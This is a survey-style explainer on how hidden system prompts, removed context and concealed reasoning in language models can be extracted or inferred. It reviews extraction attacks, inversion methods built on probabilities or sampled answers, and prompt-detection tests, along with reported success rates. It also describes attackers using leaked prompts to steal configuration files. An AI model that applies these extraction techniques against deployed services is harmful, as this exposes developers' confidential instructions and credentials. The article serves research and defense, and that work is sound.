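# Reconstructing hidden system prompts, removed context and concealed instructions in language models

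## What is hidden in a conversation with a language model, and from whom

A large language model is a program that continues text. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the model usually also receives instructions from the company that built the product, descriptions of software the model may use, documents fetched for that question, and the conversation so far. The *context* is all the text a model receives before it produces its next answer. The *system prompt* is the instructions that a developer or provider puts at the start of the context, and most products hide it from the user.

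Outsiders have been trying to read hidden prompts for years. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) mentions early reports that a Twitter user had found the prompts behind Microsoft's Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. *Prompt extraction* means getting a model to reveal hidden text by questioning it. *Prompt inversion* means estimating the text from the model's ordinary answers, without asking for it. Not everyone separates the two terms. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists among extraction attacks a method that works backward from a model's replies to fixed inputs. The difference matters because extraction gets the model to output text it holds, while inversion requires someone to infer that text. In some cases the model itself lacks the text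 and has to infer it.

### How the context is put together

In an invented example, a kitchenware shop puts an assistant on its website. The system prompt tells the assistant to be friendly, to stick to the shop's products, and never to discuss the recall of a certain kettle. A customer asks whether that kettle is all right for hard water.

Before the question reaches the model, software builds a context around it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, sorts messages by role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the maker of the application, user messages from the customer, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs the model has called. The shop's instructions would be a developer message in this scheme, though most of the literature would call them a system prompt. OpenAI may also insert system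 messages, and developers such as the shop may not know that these exist.

If the shop's assistant can look up orders, its context has to describe that tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then combines several pieces of text into a single system prompt. According to *Define tools*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, these are, in order, a stock opening sentence, formatting instructions, the tool definitions, the developer's own system prompt and the tool configuration. Anyone who extracted the whole prompt would therefore get paragraphs that the shop didn't write.

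Retrieved documents, here perhaps the kettle's product page, can go in different parts of the context. The system in *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025) puts them in the system prompt along with details about the user, but they could also have gone in the user's message. The earlier turns come next. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for these contexts, assigns the model's past outputs, reasoning and chosen actions to the assistant role. Developers can also write assistant messages. Text that someone else has put in the model's own turn, as if the model had written it, is called a *prefill*.

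A template flattens the whole list into one sequence of *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). Control tokens mark where each role's text begins, like the speakers' names in a play. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that these markers differ between model families, and the guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, shows that they can differ even between two models built on the same base model. The sequence often ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If a model's format requires this marker and it is missing, the model may continue the customer's message instead.

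The rule about the recall is therefore part of the same text as the customer's question, some way before it. The rule itself mentions the recall, and the model can draw on it for every word of the answer. Developers expect the model to give the system prompt more authority than the user's text, but models cannot yet do this perfectly. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) attributes successful attacks to this failure. Markers between the system prompt and the user's text don't help much either. Zhang and colleagues extracted prompts both from models that have a clear boundary between the two and from models that have none.

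### Four ways for text to be missing

Suppose the assistant answers the hard-water question by discussing descaling but does not mention the recall. At least four setups could produce that reply.

The simplest case is the one already described, where the instruction is in the context but the customer cannot see it. If the customer asks for the instructions and the model recites them, it is only copying text from its context, so this mostly tests whether the model can withhold that text. An outsider who works from ordinary answers has to infer the instructions, but the hidden text has helped shape every answer, so the answers contain evidence of it.

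In the next arrangement, the shop's software cuts the recall notice out of the product page before the model receives it, so now the model is the one missing the text. Ordinary products routinely remove text, mostly to save space. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, OpenAI truncates it, and the user may not know which parts the model still has. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that clears old tool results once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent tool uses and puts a placeholder where each cleared result was, while the developer's software retains the full history. A related feature replaces the whole history with a summary. Some gaps are therefore labeled and others are not, and reporting that something is missing is a much smaller achievement for a model when the gap is labeled.

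Only removing text directly tests whether a model can infer what is missing from the surrounding text. The removed words are nowhere in the sequence, so a model that identifies a missing recall notice must have either inferred it from the remaining text or remembered it from training. The remaining text might include a warranty paragraph that refers to "the notice above" or a refund form with no stated reason. If the recall made the news before the model's training ended, the model may have learned about it then, so experimenters have to use documents that the model cannot have seen.

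A third possibility is that the shop trained the rule into the model. If it trained the model further on thousands of conversations in which an assistant steers away from recalls, the context need not contain any sentence about them. Major providers do this at a large scale. OpenAI trains its models toward the principles in its specification, and some of those rules apply regardless of the instructions in any message. A model asked to repeat a trained rule has no text in its context to copy. It can at best describe its own habits, and the description may be accurate without matching any text that ever existed. Even when a written rule exists, the model's behavior can differ from it; OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

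Finally, the model may have written about the recall in text that the provider withheld. Many current models produce *hidden reasoning*, which is text written before the answer that the provider does not show in full. The shop's assistant might note there that the kettle is under recall, that it must not say so, and that descaling is a safe subject. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that customers pay for these tokens but can see at most a summary. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes the same arrangement, in which no setting returns the raw reasoning and a different model writes the summary. OpenAI's specification says the reasoning is hidden for competitive reasons and because it may contain unaligned content. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the main reason is to prevent distillation, which here means using one model's output to train another without permission.

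Hidden reasoning can move from one of these situations to another. Anthropic returns it to developers in encrypted form so that they can send it back with the next turn. Anthropic reports that a user could get Claude to print the contents of an encrypted block by editing the conversation before it, which is extraction because the model had the text. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the reasoning is dropped between steps. A model that explains at the next step why it talked about descaling is guessing about text it no longer has, much as an outside reader would.

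Results from one arrangement do not carry over to another. A model that recites the kettle instruction is leaking text it was given, which does not show how well it can infer text it was not given. Working out the recall from a page with parts missing requires inference and leaks nothing.

### What a customer could conclude from the replies

The customer sees only the replies. Suppose the customer asks about a kettle and receives the reply, "I'm not able to discuss recalls for this product." A refusal this specific suggests an instruction on the subject, but it could also come from a broader rule against safety questions, from caution that the model's maker trained in, or from something outside the model. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that blocks suspicious questions before they reach the model and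 returns a standard denial. The customer can learn a little by asking the same question about a toaster. If the toaster gets the same refusal, the refusal is not specific to the kettle. If it does not, the customer knows that the kettle is treated differently, but not whether the cause is in the prompt, the weights or a filter.

An oddly chosen word is a weaker clue. For example, the answer about hard water might refer to "affected units" when nobody has mentioned anything that affects them. That wording is typical of recall notices, but it is also common in customer-service writing, and it may have come from a retrieved manual or an earlier turn. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, an assistant for a company named Acme ends its reply by thanking the customer for shopping there. That line comes from the customer's own preferences, which the developer had pasted into the instructions, though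 an observer would naturally attribute it to the shop.

How strongly such a word suggests a hidden instruction depends on the ratio of its probability if the instruction exists to its probability if it does not. Suppose "affected units" appears in one answer in 100 with a recall instruction and in one in 1,000 without, a ratio of 10. A customer who had put the chance of such an instruction at 1 percent should now put it at about 9 percent, which is a substantial increase but still far from certainty. Seeing the same word in several fresh conversations, and never in conversations about other kettles, would raise the estimate much further.

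The third clue is a stray closing tag named "restricted topics" at the end of a reply. It suggests that the hidden text is divided into labeled parts and that one of them lists forbidden subjects, though the tag alone does not reveal which subjects. This clue may also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally includes internal tags in its visible output when a developer switches its reasoning off. The model may also be imitating markup from its training data, or the shop's developer may have made a mistake in a template. An unusual label is better evidence than a common one such as "instructions", because a model is less likely to produce it just by imitating its training data.

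The customer could ask the model for its system prompt, but a fluent reply is weak evidence by itself, because models can write a plausible system prompt that never existed. Researchers add a *consistency check*, in which they ask many times in different words and trust a reconstruction more when the attempts agree.

### Why people want the hidden text

Some people try to recover a hidden prompt so they can copy a product. Many applications run on a model that anyone can rent or download. Zhang and colleagues argue that the prompt is the "secret sauce" of these applications, and that whoever has it can more or less reproduce the service. People also sell prompts on marketplaces. Prompts have grown longer too, and Li and colleagues collected some of 4,000 tokens and more from commercial services. These contain tool definitions, step-by-step logic and safety rules, so copying one saves a good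 deal of work.

Others are preparing an attack. When the text of a prompt is otherwise harmless, its value to them lies in privileged details, such as a password or how the tools connect. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites a disclosed weakness in the coding agent Windsurf, where attackers could use what they had learned from the prompt to abuse a poorly protected page-reading tool and steal configuration files. In the shop example, such an attacker would want the exact name of the order-lookup tool and would have no interest in the recall.

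Customers, by contrast, have an interest in checking the hidden instructions. If a shop tells its assistant not to mention that a kettle is dangerous, the public has reason to know. OpenAI commits to being transparent when it significantly changes model behavior, including through system messages, and its models are supposed to tell users when they have left something out because of legal requirements. Outsiders can't check such promises without a way to learn what the hidden messages contain. Some providers publish part of this text.

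Some people are also simply curious about why a chatbot behaves as it does. The programmer Simon Willison reads system prompts as an unofficial manual. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) suggests that a prompt is often a list of what the model used to do before someone told it to stop. A user baffled by a refusal may find the reason in the prompt.

### What counts as recovering it

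Nearly all of these people have *black-box access*, meaning they can send text and read replies but cannot see the model's weights or internal values. In a simple chatbot, the reply to a question q under a hidden prompt p is LM(p, q), the language model's output given both. Li and colleagues write the visible output as, in effect, y = f(LM(p, q)), where f is everything the application does to the model's text before anyone sees it. For a simple chatbot, f changes nothing, but for an agent that operates a phone or a website, it may remove all the words and leave only taps and clicks, which makes reconstruction harder.

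*Verbatim recovery* means recovering the hidden wording itself, and *semantic recovery* means recovering its meaning in other words. Zhang and colleagues use two tests of wording. The strict test requires every sentence of the prompt to appear in the guess. The looser test takes the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and requires it to cover at least 90 percent of the prompt. A guess can pass the looser test and still get the meaning badly wrong. If the shop's prompt is 100 tokens long and a guess misses only the word "never", the guess passes with 99 percent but tells the assistant to discuss the recall.

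Li and colleagues give a similar case with real scores. Their target instruction tells an agent to open the user's calendar and summarize coming events. A version that tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a terse version with the right meaning scored 27. They therefore also compare function by asking a model the same ordinary questions under the true prompt and the reconstructed one and measuring how similar the outputs are. This test won't reveal that a reconstruction lacks the recall rule unless a question touches on the kettle.

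Scoring the wording or meaning of a reconstruction requires the *original text*, the true hidden text, which an experimenter knows or a company later publishes. It was rarely available for the early reports on Bing Chat and Copilot.

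## How much of a prompt can be worked out from the answers

The kitchenware shop's customer can treat the hidden prompt as an unknown quantity and the replies as measurements of it. Call the prompt p and the replies y. The model turns a given p into particular replies with some probability, P(y given p). The customer has the replies and wants the reverse, P(p given y), which Bayes' rule supplies:

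P(p given y) is proportional to P(p) × P(y given p)

P(p) is the prior, meaning how plausible the prompt was before any reply arrived. P(y given p) measures how well the prompt accounts for the replies.

Suppose the customer has a list of 1,000 equally likely candidate prompts, one of which is the true one. The odds on the true prompt start at 1 to 999. If each reply is independent of the others and doubles those odds, they are 2ⁿ to 999 after n replies. The true prompt has about an even chance after ten replies (1,024 to 999), a 98.5 percent chance after sixteen, and a chance above 99 percent after seventeen, when the odds are about 131 to 1.

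The assumed doubling is optimistic. If two candidates differ only in the rule about the kettle recall, an answer about toasters is equally probable under both, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Asking the same question again helps only if the model varies its answer. Some candidates can never be told apart. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompts "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". If one of the 999 rivals behaves exactly like the true prompt, the probability of the true one cannot rise above 50 percent, however many replies the customer collects.

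The customer also has no list of candidate prompts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰⁰ different prompts of 200 tokens, and although most are gibberish, there are still far too many sensible ones to check. If the true prompt is missing from the list, the calculation still increases confidence in whichever candidate fits best.

More analysis of the same replies cannot supply information about the prompt that the replies lack. Let z be anything computed from the replies y, such as a summary or another model's commentary. Once y is known, z has the same probability whichever prompt p was used, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and P(p given y and z) equals P(p given y). The general result is called the data-processing inequality. A trained program can still be better than a person at working out the prompt, because it has a better prior and a better estimate of which replies a prompt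 tends to produce. But any detail in its output that the replies do not support must come from that prior.

### Reading the probabilities behind the text

Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but the text shows only the chosen token. Someone who sees the probabilities therefore has at least as much evidence about the prompt as someone who sees only the text.

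Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover prompts from a model's next-token probabilities, in *Language Model Inversion*. They began by replacing one word near the start of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and comparing the probabilities before and after. Far from the replaced word, the most likely tokens had almost the same probabilities as before, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones. Unlikely tokens almost never appear in the model's output, so someone reading only the output would miss most of these differences.

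To build an inverter, the researchers collected 2.33 million instructions, gave each one to Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, and recorded the probability it gave each possible next token. This produced a list of 32,000 numbers per instruction. They took the logarithms, cut each list into 42 pieces and fed the pieces, in place of words, into T5, a small model that converts one text into another. They trained T5 to write out the instruction that had produced each list.

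They scored the results in four ways, and most later work has used the same measures. Exact match counts the prompts recovered without error. BLEU, on a scale up to 100, measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Token F1 combines the share of guessed tokens that are in the true prompt with the share of true tokens that are in the guess. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent their meaning.

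On the chat version of Llama-2, the inverter recovered 23.4 percent of the held-out prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 58. A second inverter, which was given only text sampled from the model, recovered none exactly and had a BLEU of 26. That fits the argument about lost information, although the second inverter had only one answer per prompt to work from.

The errors show the influence of the prior. The inverter turned a question about the Charles "Chick" Evans Memorial Scholarship into one about the "Charles E. Chen Scholarship Program". It turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about *The Catcher in the Rye*, and gave that book's correct year of publication. Both outputs have the right form and read naturally, so a reader without the original text could not tell which parts T5 had filled in.

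Commercial services rarely provide all these probabilities, but Morris and colleagues found a way to recover them from services that let customers add a bias to a chosen token. The observer raises the bias on, say, "kettle" until the model outputs "kettle". The smallest bias that does this equals the gap in log probability between "kettle" and the token the model would otherwise have output. A binary search finds the gap quickly, but the observer has to repeat it for every token in the vocabulary.

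### Using more text instead

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, used more answers instead of the probabilities. Their method, output2prompt, takes 64 answers to the same hidden prompt, sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common so that the answers differ. T5 encodes each answer separately, then generates one prompt from all the encodings. This uses much less memory than encoding the answers together and loses little accuracy. After training on 30,000 prompts, output2prompt recovered 21.1 percent of the Llama-2 Chat prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 56.8. These scores are close to those of the inverter that used the probabilities.

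Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 raised BLEU only from 56.8 to 57.7, whereas in the idealized example the 192 extra answers would have removed all doubt. The plateau may be partly due to the inverter having been trained on 64 answers at a time.

Recovering a system prompt from answers requires someone to supply the questions. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov used four, each asking for 16 short items, such as sentences in which the assistant describes itself or situations where it would be useful. These would pass through a filter as ordinary questions, though they come much closer to asking for the instructions than a question about hard water does. For training data, they had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write 25,000 system prompts from the names and descriptions of real apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. On further prompts of the same kind, output2prompt had a BLEU of 36.8 and a cosine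 similarity of 98.1. On 29 real prompts from the store, BLEU fell to 6.4 and cosine similarity to 89.9, probably because output2prompt had learned how GPT-3.5 writes system prompts, which is a poor guide to what people write.

The lengths of the reconstructions support the same conclusion. The training prompts were about 200 tokens long. When the hidden prompts averaged 108 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 173, and when the hidden prompts averaged 433, the reconstructions averaged 204. Cosine similarity stayed above 97 in both cases, so it changes little even when a reconstruction is less than half as long as the original. It can also be fairly high when little of the wording matches: in the tests by Morris and colleagues, GPT-3.5 had a cosine similarity of 78 when it guessed prompts after seeing a few examples, with a BLEU of 4 and no exact recoveries.

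Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, replaced training with a search that needs only five answers. They first gave GPT-3.5 a single answer about start-up ideas. It produced a prompt that mentioned customer service and cybersecurity, which were in that answer but not in the true prompt. Details that vary across five answers to the same prompt probably did not come from the prompt.

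In the full method, GPT-3.5 first proposes five candidate prompts. The program runs each candidate and counts the words its response shares with each of the five real answers. The candidate's score is the average of the mean count and the highest count. GPT-3.5 then describes how each response differs from the real answers and revises the candidate to reduce those differences, and the program keeps the candidates that score best. After five rounds and 230 queries, the program returns the top candidate. This is a crude version of Bayes' rule, in which word overlap stands in for P(y given p) and the kinds of prompts GPT-3.5 tends to propose stand in for the prior.

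On 100 prompts from five public collections, the same reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 90.1 under one OpenAI embedding model and 71.2 under a newer one, so a cosine score means little unless the embedding model is named.

The search did worst on prompts that restrict the answer. One told the model to act as an artist who draws in keyboard characters and never explains the drawing. All five answers were the same picture of a cat, and the search returned a request for a picture of a cat. The only sign of the rule against explaining was the lack of explanations, which an ordinary request for a drawing would also produce.

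### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, went back to the probabilities and found that most of them are redundant. Just before it computes the probabilities, a model has a much shorter list of D numbers, h. Each token i has its own fixed weights wᵢ, and its log probability is wᵢ · h minus a constant that is the same for all tokens. Subtracting the log probability of some reference token r removes the constant:

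log P(i) − log P(r) = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Each difference of this kind is a linear function of h. In general, D of them determine h up to a linear transformation that the observer does not know, and the remaining probabilities add no information. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 values contain the same information as all 100,277.

Lossless compression made it practical to use the probabilities from many steps of the answer, where the older method had used only the first. With one step, the new inverter recovered 24.3 percent of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly, against 23.4 percent for the best version of the older one. These results should be close, since lossless compression doesn't change the evidence. With 64 steps, the new inverter recovered 51.1 percent. The later steps help because answers tend to echo the prompt, sometimes in other words. In one case, the inverter could recover the word "afraid"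 only after the model had written "fear".

The results depend heavily on the kind of prompt, as the BLEU scores that Nazir and colleagues report for Llama 2 Chat show.

| Hidden prompts | output2prompt (text only) | Nazir and colleagues (probabilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those in training | 56.8 | 79.4 |
| Requests for code | 61.2 | 85.0 |
| Requests from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset | 17.9 | 39.3 |
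| System prompts from the GPT Store | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| System prompts that assign a role | 2.7 | 7.7 |

The last two rows matter most to the shop's customer, and both methods do badly on them. Nazir and colleagues think this is because providers train chat models not to reveal system messages. A poor match with the training data probably contributes, since further training on just 50 system prompts raised their GPT Store score from 10.8 to 16.4. They left cosine similarity out of their results because nearly every method scores very high on it.

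Ye and colleagues tried to reduce the amount of training data needed. A separate inverter has to learn from examples how the target model relates prompts to answers, although the target already contains much of that knowledge. They therefore use the unchanged target to write out the prompt, and train only an encoder that turns answers into an input for it. The encoder first learns to give similar representations to answers from the same prompt and different ones to answers from different prompts. It then learns from pairs of answers and prompts to produce inputs that make the target reproduce the right prompt.

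The method recovered 10.43 percent of user prompts given to Llama-2 Chat exactly, averaged over eight datasets, while output2prompt recovered 3.99 percent. For system prompts, the method recovered two out of 500 exactly, or 0.40 percent. It also needs the target model's weights, so the customer could use it only if the shop's assistant ran on an open model.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, train a language model to predict the previous token instead of the next. They start with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, and have it generate up to 256 tokens from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They reverse these sequences and train a new model on them from scratch, then train it briefly on 400 real prompts with Qwen's responses. Given a new response, the backward model predicts the text that came before it, which is the prompt.

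On 100 test prompts, this method had a BLEU of 63, compared with 41 for output2prompt retrained for Qwen. Output2prompt was slightly ahead on three looser measures, including cosine similarity. Suhail and colleagues also report an "exact match" of 64.77, but that cannot be the share of prompts recovered whole. Each whole recovery would score 100 on BLEU, so the average BLEU would be at least 64.77, and it is 63.08. The test prompts were short, mostly 25 to 30 tokens. With Llama-2 as the target, BLEU fell to 17.

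The backward model can also sample several prompts for one answer from an estimate of P(p given y). For an answer about competitors' pricing, the third of seven samples matched the true prompt word for word, but an observer with only the answer would have had no reason to pick it.

The target models in all these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how much of a prompt can be worked out from a current commercial model's answers.

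### Checking whether a known prompt is in use

Recognizing a prompt is easier than reconstructing one. A developer who suspects a rival of copying its system prompt already knows which prompt to test for. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues designed a test called Prompt Detective for this situation in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). In *Don't Change My View* (2025), Kröger and Barkett describe how the test works and use it to detect when a provider has given a chatbot a political or religious slant.

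The developer puts the same n questions to the rival's service and to a model running the known prompt, and collects k answers to each question from both. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers. The developer averages the lists for each side and calculates the test statistic, s, which is the cosine similarity of the two averages.

To interpret s, the developer needs to know how similar two batches of answers from the same prompt would be. The test estimates this by pooling the 2k answers to each question, shuffling them, splitting them into two groups of k and computing the similarity again, many times over. If both sides use the same prompt, the shuffled groups should be about as similar to each other as the original groups were. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the similarity is s or lower. If it is under 0.05, the test classifies the prompts as distinct.

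If the p-value is above the threshold, the test has found insufficient evidence that the prompts differ. The test can therefore provide evidence against the claim that the rival copied the prompt, but it cannot prove the claim, because two different prompts will look the same if none of the questions involve their differences. The test also assumes that both sides run the same model. If they don't, it may detect a difference between the models instead of the prompts.

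Kröger and Barkett measured the test's errors on versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 by adding a slant to some system prompts and leaving others unchanged. Across all experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 changes (about 2 percent) and raised false alarms in 5 of 196 unchanged cases (about 3 percent). Some changes were meant to be hard to detect. One set of prompts told the model to be a believer in a conspiracy theory but not to mention the belief, and the questions were about politics in general. The test missed at most one of these changes for each model. There is less evidence from realistic prompts, because the Grok 4 experiment repeated its comparison with a single altered version of the published prompt.

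Running the test regularly also increases the chance of a false alarm. At a threshold of 5 percent, 20 checks on an unchanged service have about a 64 percent chance of producing at least one.

The test works for a developer who has the exact text, but it is too sensitive for the shop's customer to use to confirm a reconstruction. According to Kröger and Barkett, Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can cause a detectable shift. A reconstruction that got the recall rule right but worded everything else differently would probably fail.

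### Whether a prompt that behaves the same is as good

Many of these researchers argue that the wording hardly matters. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov call exact recovery "overkill" for someone who wants to clone an app, because a prompt with the same overall meaning will do. Suhail and colleagues tested a similar idea by feeding reconstructed prompts back into Qwen and comparing the new responses with the original ones. The prompts from Li and Klabjan's search shared almost no wording with the originals (BLEU 2.35), but their responses had a cosine similarity of 88.8 to the original responses. The backward model's prompts were much more accurate, yet their responses scored about the same, at 88.1.

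This is weaker support than it looks, because the search selects prompts whose responses resemble the observed ones and so should do well on that comparison. Even so, the wording of its responses was far off, with a BLEU of 14 against 65 for the backward model. The averages for the search are also very uncertain. Some other evidence for equal behavior comes from a model's judgment of the prompts. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov show GPT-4o the original and reconstructed system prompts and ask whether they would be likely to produce similar outputs. By this measure 99 percent of their reconstructions of GPT-3.5's prompts succeeded, but nobody ran the two versions side by side.

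Comparing responses cannot reveal a rule that no question triggers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historian, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user enters the word "CHANGE". An observer who does not know the keyword sees only the historian, so output2prompt would recover only that half of the prompt.

Rare topics cause the same trouble as secret keywords. If one customer question in 1,000 is about the recalled kettle, a set of 64 ordinary questions has about a 94 percent chance of missing it. An observer would need about 3,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of including at least one about the kettle. A hidden subject occasionally leaks into an unrelated answer, such as a story, but an observer cannot count on it.

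Whether a prompt that produces the same behavior is good enough therefore depends on what someone wants it for. Li and Klabjan inferred prompts from good marketing plans, game designs and song lyrics, then used those prompts to write new examples. In blind comparisons, students preferred the results to text made from standard templates in 66 of 84 judgments. People who want more writing of the same kind don't need the original words. An attacker after a password in the prompt needs the exact characters, and ordinary answers may never depend on them. A customer who wants to know what the shop has told its assistant to conceal needs the rule itself. The prompt "Be friendly and give practical advice about kettles" would reproduce the answer about descaling quite well, but it leaves out the recall.

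## Extraction experiments in which the hidden text is known

A customer who asks the shop's assistant for its instructions could learn rules that its ordinary answers never depend on, but would have nothing to compare the reply with. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing the hidden prompt themselves, asking the model for it and comparing the replies with the original.

### Eleven models and three sets of prompts

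Zhang and colleagues published the founding experiment of this kind in 2023 and revised the paper in 2024. They tested 11 models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama-2-chat, and six models that other groups had built from Meta's open models. The hidden prompts came from three collections: task instructions written by a language model, opening messages from shared ChatGPT conversations, and instructions to play a role, such as a food critic. The researchers did not tell the models to keep the prompts secret.

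For each prompt, they asked for the hidden text in 105 ways, five written by hand and 100 paraphrased from those by GPT-4. Each request started a fresh conversation. When GPT-4 was the target, they used only the 15 requests that had worked best in development, to save money. A program then chose one reply as its guess at the hidden text.

The table shows the percentage of guesses that passed each wording test described earlier, the strict one (every sentence) and the looser one (90 percent of the tokens).

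| Hidden prompts | GPT-4, strict | GPT-4, looser | Llama-2-chat 70B, strict | Llama-2-chat 70B, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions (500) | 70.0 | 76.2 | 88.0 | 99.8 |
| Messages to ChatGPT (200) | 52.0 | 87.6 | 43.2 | 91.8 |
| Role instructions (153) | 68.0 | 94.1 | 47.7 | 94.1 |

Averaged over the three collections, 63.3 percent of the guesses for GPT-4 passed the strict test and 86.0 percent passed the looser one. For the largest Llama-2-chat model, the averages were 59.6 and 95.2 percent. Alpaca had the lowest score on the looser test, about 68 percent.

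The two tests can give very different results for the same model. With the smallest Llama-2-chat, 14.4 percent of the guesses at role instructions passed the strict test and 76.5 percent passed the looser one. Some of the difference comes from trivial changes in spacing or capital letters, but a guess with a real error can also pass the looser test. One hidden prompt contained an instruction to label a number "Good" if it was greater than or equal to 0.5. The guess had "greater than 0.5" instead and still passed, with 90.9 percent of the tokens.

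Neither test penalizes added text. One guess passed the strict test even though it included sentences from the researchers' own request. By the same standard, a guess at the shop's prompt could include an invented rule and still count as a full recovery.

A failed extraction can also be informative. In one hidden prompt, the task was to read a text and decide who was speaking. GPT-4 replied that there was no text to analyze and asked for one. The reply contained only 22 percent of the prompt's tokens, but a reader could roughly infer the task from it.

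Extraction succeeded slightly more often on models with higher scores on a general knowledge test (a correlation of 0.28). With only 11 models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the percentages are weak evidence of how readily a current model discloses its prompt.

### Scoring one reply against the others

Both tests need the original text, which the shop's customer does not have. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a version of the text classifier DeBERTa to estimate how much of the hidden prompt a reply contains by comparing that reply with the others.

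Call the replies e₁, e₂ and so on. To score one of them, eᵢ, the program puts it first and adds the others after it in a random order, π. The classifier reads the whole sequence and predicts the share of the hidden prompt's tokens that eᵢ contains. Because the order of the other replies should not matter, the program averages the predictions over eight random orders:

P(eᵢ) = average over π of f(eᵢ given the other replies in order π)

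Here f is the classifier's prediction. The program returns the reply with the highest P as its guess and reports P as its confidence. The researchers trained the classifier on 16,000 examples built from a separate set of prompts, for which they could calculate the true share.

This is a consistency check done by a trained model. Suppose 60 of the shop assistant's replies contain almost the same sentence about the kettle recall, and the others are refusals or advice about descaling. The agreement suggests that the model copied the sentence, because invented sentences would probably vary more. The classifier is trained on many sets of true and false replies, so it can learn how much agreement to expect from copying.

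The researchers measured the estimator's precision, the share of accepted guesses that were correct. At a 90 percent confidence threshold, precision was above 90 percent on every collection for five of the models and above 80 percent for Alpaca.

These figures overstate how well the estimator works, because most guesses were correct to begin with. For the largest Llama-2-chat model, about 95 percent of all guesses were correct by the looser test. Alpaca's result is better evidence that the estimator works, since only 54 to 78 percent of the guesses for that model passed the same test, depending on the collection.

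A good guess at the hidden prompt can also help identify the model behind a service. Zhang and colleagues set up 60 services on six models, ran each guessed prompt on all six, and chose the model whose outputs shared the most wording with the service's. They were right 71.7 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent by chance. This could help with tests like Prompt Detective, which assume that the service and the tester run the same model.

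### Longer prompts and filtered outputs

In the 2023 experiment, prompt length had almost no correlation with the share of tokens recovered (−0.07). But the prompts were fairly short, and the researchers had excluded messages to ChatGPT longer than 256 tokens. In November 2026, Li and colleagues reported tests on prompts many times longer.

The researchers used 150 prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest, about 100 tokens long, only describe a persona. The second level adds an output format or tools, and the third, at about 500 tokens, adds multi-step logic. The fourth adds defenses, including decoy prompts. The fifth consists of the long commercial prompts mentioned earlier. Many of these came from public collections of leaked prompts, which may contain errors. Any such errors do not affect the scoring, because the researchers put the texts into GPT-4o's context themselves and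 knew exactly what it contained.

A direct request did worse on all five measures the team plotted as the levels rose. Since each level adds structure or defenses as well as length, the experiment cannot show how much of the decline length alone caused. The team then had the model write out its reasoning, its tool calls and a final answer, and used a script to remove everything but the answer, which also lowered the scores.

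The extraction method ExtraHerO starts from a generic outline of a system prompt and fills it in one part at a time. Language models write the questions and revise the draft after each reply. If the revisions keep pointing in the same direction while the draft gains many new words, the program treats the new words as probably made up and switches to a different line of questions.

On GPT-4o, ExtraHerO's reconstructions had an average sentence similarity of 75.1 to the originals, measured by comparing embeddings of the two texts. The best earlier method scored 62.6. The team also had a model list each prompt's important names, terms and tools, and counted how many appeared in the reconstruction. ExtraHerO recovered 30.9 percent of these keywords, compared with 20.0 percent for the best earlier method and 0.3 percent for output2prompt, which infers prompts from ordinary answers.

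Simpler methods reproduced the exact wording better. Direct requests had an average BLEU of 11.3, while ExtraHerO had 5.0. The standard deviation for direct requests was 26.8, which suggests that a few replies were close to complete and most recovered almost none of the wording. ExtraHerO more reliably produces a rough account of the prompt, but an exact password is more likely to appear in one of the rare, nearly complete replies to a direct request.

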